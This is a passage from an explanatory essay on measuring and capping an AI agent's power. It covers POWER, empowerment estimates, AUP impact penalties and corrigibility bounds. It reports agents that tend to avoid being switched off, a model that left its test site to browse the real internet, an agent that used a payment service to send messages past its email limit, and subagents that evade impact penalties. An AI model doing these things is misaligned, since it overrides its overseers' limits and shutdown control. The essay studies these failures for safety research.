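An absolute ceiling needs a measure of how much an agent can do overall. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define one by averaging attainable utility over many goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

For each goal, V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from situation s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. E averages over the goals, and the factor in front converts the total to an average per step.

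Suppose each situation's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent can only stay where it is, so its POWER is 1/2. If an agent can move to either of two situations and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With ten situations, its POWER is 10/11. Each extra option adds less than the one before.

Their main theorems do not depend on rewards being random in this way. Suppose the futures open to the agent from A include a relabelled copy of all those open to it from B. Then swapping the labels turns every goal that makes B the better position into one that makes A better. So among all the relabelled versions of any goal, A has more POWER than B in at least half of the cases where they differ. A similar argument shows that agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to avoid being switched off, since being switched off leaves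 them only one future.

"Most goals" here means most relabellings, all counted equally, but designers do not pick goals at random. POWER also depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal in the average is to be switched off, an agent has the most POWER when it is off. The theorems concern agents that act optimally in finite worlds they can fully observe, although Turner extends some of them to other ways of making decisions.

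Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how far positions can be ranked by power when an agent's goals are unknown. If one position lets an agent bring about everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to prefer it. But most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what such an agent would choose.

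The proof uses two positions, illustrated here with four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

| Agent's goal | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Get one good outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |
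| Average over random values from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The two positions score the same when averaged over random goals, but each is clearly better for some agents. A regulator who sets a ceiling on POWER therefore has to decide which kinds of goal to worry about. Tarsney finds an exception for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, which almost any agent would prefer to nearly any other position. The choice of goals should matter much less for a ceiling meant only to prevent near-absolute power.

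### Measuring the options of language-model agents

A related measure needs no goals at all. Empowerment is the amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions carry about the situations it later reaches. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimated it from records of what agents did. In one test, an agent running a shop's website had to find a username and password on a hidden page. It logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. (True empowerment cannot be negative, but the estimate can.)

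The password raised the score because of what it let the agent do next. This is encouraging, because a weighted sum of holdings cannot give a password a sensible weight.

Measuring empowerment can also mislead. One model scored high on a set of Reddit tasks partly because it left the test site in 40 percent of its runs and browsed the real internet. In a customer-service test, weaker models scored higher because they invented invalid commands and received many different error messages. Song and colleagues add that empowerment does not capture influence over what others believe and decide. The measure seems useful for flagging events such as a login, but too unreliable to use as a cap.

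### What counts as doing nothing

If the shop does nothing on the day its hosting bill is due, it loses its website. Compared with doing nothing, paying the bill is a large change, so AUP would discourage it. The owner can define the default as "keep paying existing bills", but then somebody has to write a sensible default for every situation.

The penalty can also be too small when an action's effect is delayed. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 per step, and the agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. With γ at 0.996, disabling it now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable it at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although the difference between staying on and being switched off is about 250. A version of AUP without a model of the grid failed the off-switch test for this reason. The remedy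 is to compare acting once and then doing nothing with doing nothing throughout, which requires a model that can predict several steps ahead.

### Who works out what the agent could do

Working out the most an agent could achieve for a goal requires finding the best plan for that goal. This is feasible on a small grid, but finding the best plan for winning a supermarket contract is about as hard as winning the contract. The owner could have the agent try each auxiliary goal in a closed test, but success there gives only a lower limit on the agent's ability, and setting a ceiling requires an upper limit.

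The estimates would often come from the agent, which can be wrong about itself. Qwen, for example, may well not have counted a payment service as a way to send messages before it reached its email limit in the 72-hour business trial. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five language models to write formal models of nine simple games with known rules, three times each. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a strict check that they worked as programs, but only 28 matched the reference version exactly. Some mismatches were probably harmless, since there is more than one reasonable way to model a game. The main error was adding structure that the reference did not have, and an agent that imagines moves it cannot make will misjudge what it can do.

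Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends the AUP penalty to agents that are unsure what situation they are in, and makes low impact one of several rules that outweigh the task. For a single decision, the chance that the agent breaks a rule is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × model error)

where C is smaller when the rules outweigh the task by more. This is reassuring if the errors are small. Nayebi also proves a version for many steps, but its assumptions are very restrictive. One safety margin, which is at most the weight on low impact, has to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights. That sum is more than four times the weight on low impact, so γ has to be below 1/9. An agent that values the next step at less than a ninth of the present one could hardly run a shop.

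### Abilities held by someone else

AUP measures what the agent itself could do, so abilities it hands to another program can go unpenalized. The researcher Stuart Armstrong raised this objection in 2020. Suppose the shop's agent sets up a second program that only fills the shop's orders. The agent cannot use it for small jobs, large jobs or the supermarket contract, so the agent's attainable values hardly change. No penalty limits how much money and compute the second program can gather.

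Nayebi answers this by requiring every program that an agent creates to inherit the same rules. That helps if the owner can tell when the agent is creating a program, which is harder when the agent hires an outside service. The inherited rules also limit each program separately. Ten copies that each stay below a ceiling may together be capable of far more than one copy, so the ceiling has to cover what they could achieve jointly.

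The sum also leaves out people's abilities. As Djaffal and colleagues point out, AUP works from the agent's own perspective. An agent could leave its customers much worse off without changing what it can do itself. Another line of research tries to preserve people's power directly, but this requires working out what all those people could do.

### Where the exchange rates went

For resources the agent can trade, attainable utility comes close to solving the exchange-rate problem. An extra GPU-hour is worth between 1 dollar (the selling price) and 2 dollars (the buying price), whatever the shop's goal. It is worth 2 dollars for small jobs and 1 dollar for large ones.

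Adding up the first two goals as in the table makes a GPU-hour count as about 1.41 dollars, or 1.58 if the owner counts small jobs double. Whatever goals the owner chooses, this rate stays between the selling price and the buying price of a GPU-hour, so the choice matters less when resources convert more easily. The owner can also cap each goal separately at what the shop can achieve today instead of adding the goals up. This gives two limits on the shop's total holdings, 1,200 dollars with each GPU-hour counted as 2 dollars and 1,100 dollars with each counted as 1. Together, the two limits allow exactly what the shop could obtain by trading.

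The contact has no such range, because the shop can neither buy nor sell it. If the owner leaves the supermarket contract off the list of goals, the penalty for meeting the buyer is zero. If the owner counts the contract double, the penalty rises from 0.40 to 0.80. The owner is still setting an exchange rate, but now does so by choosing which goals to list and how much each one counts.

Outside a simple grid world, random goals still depend on someone's choices. A program can give a random reward to every arrangement of a few squares, but nobody can list every situation a business might reach. Someone has to decide how to describe those situations, and a description in terms of bank balances will make money matter more than one in terms of customers. Still, an owner will probably find it easier to decide which outcomes an agent should not be able to bring about than how many GPU-hours an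 acquaintance is worth.
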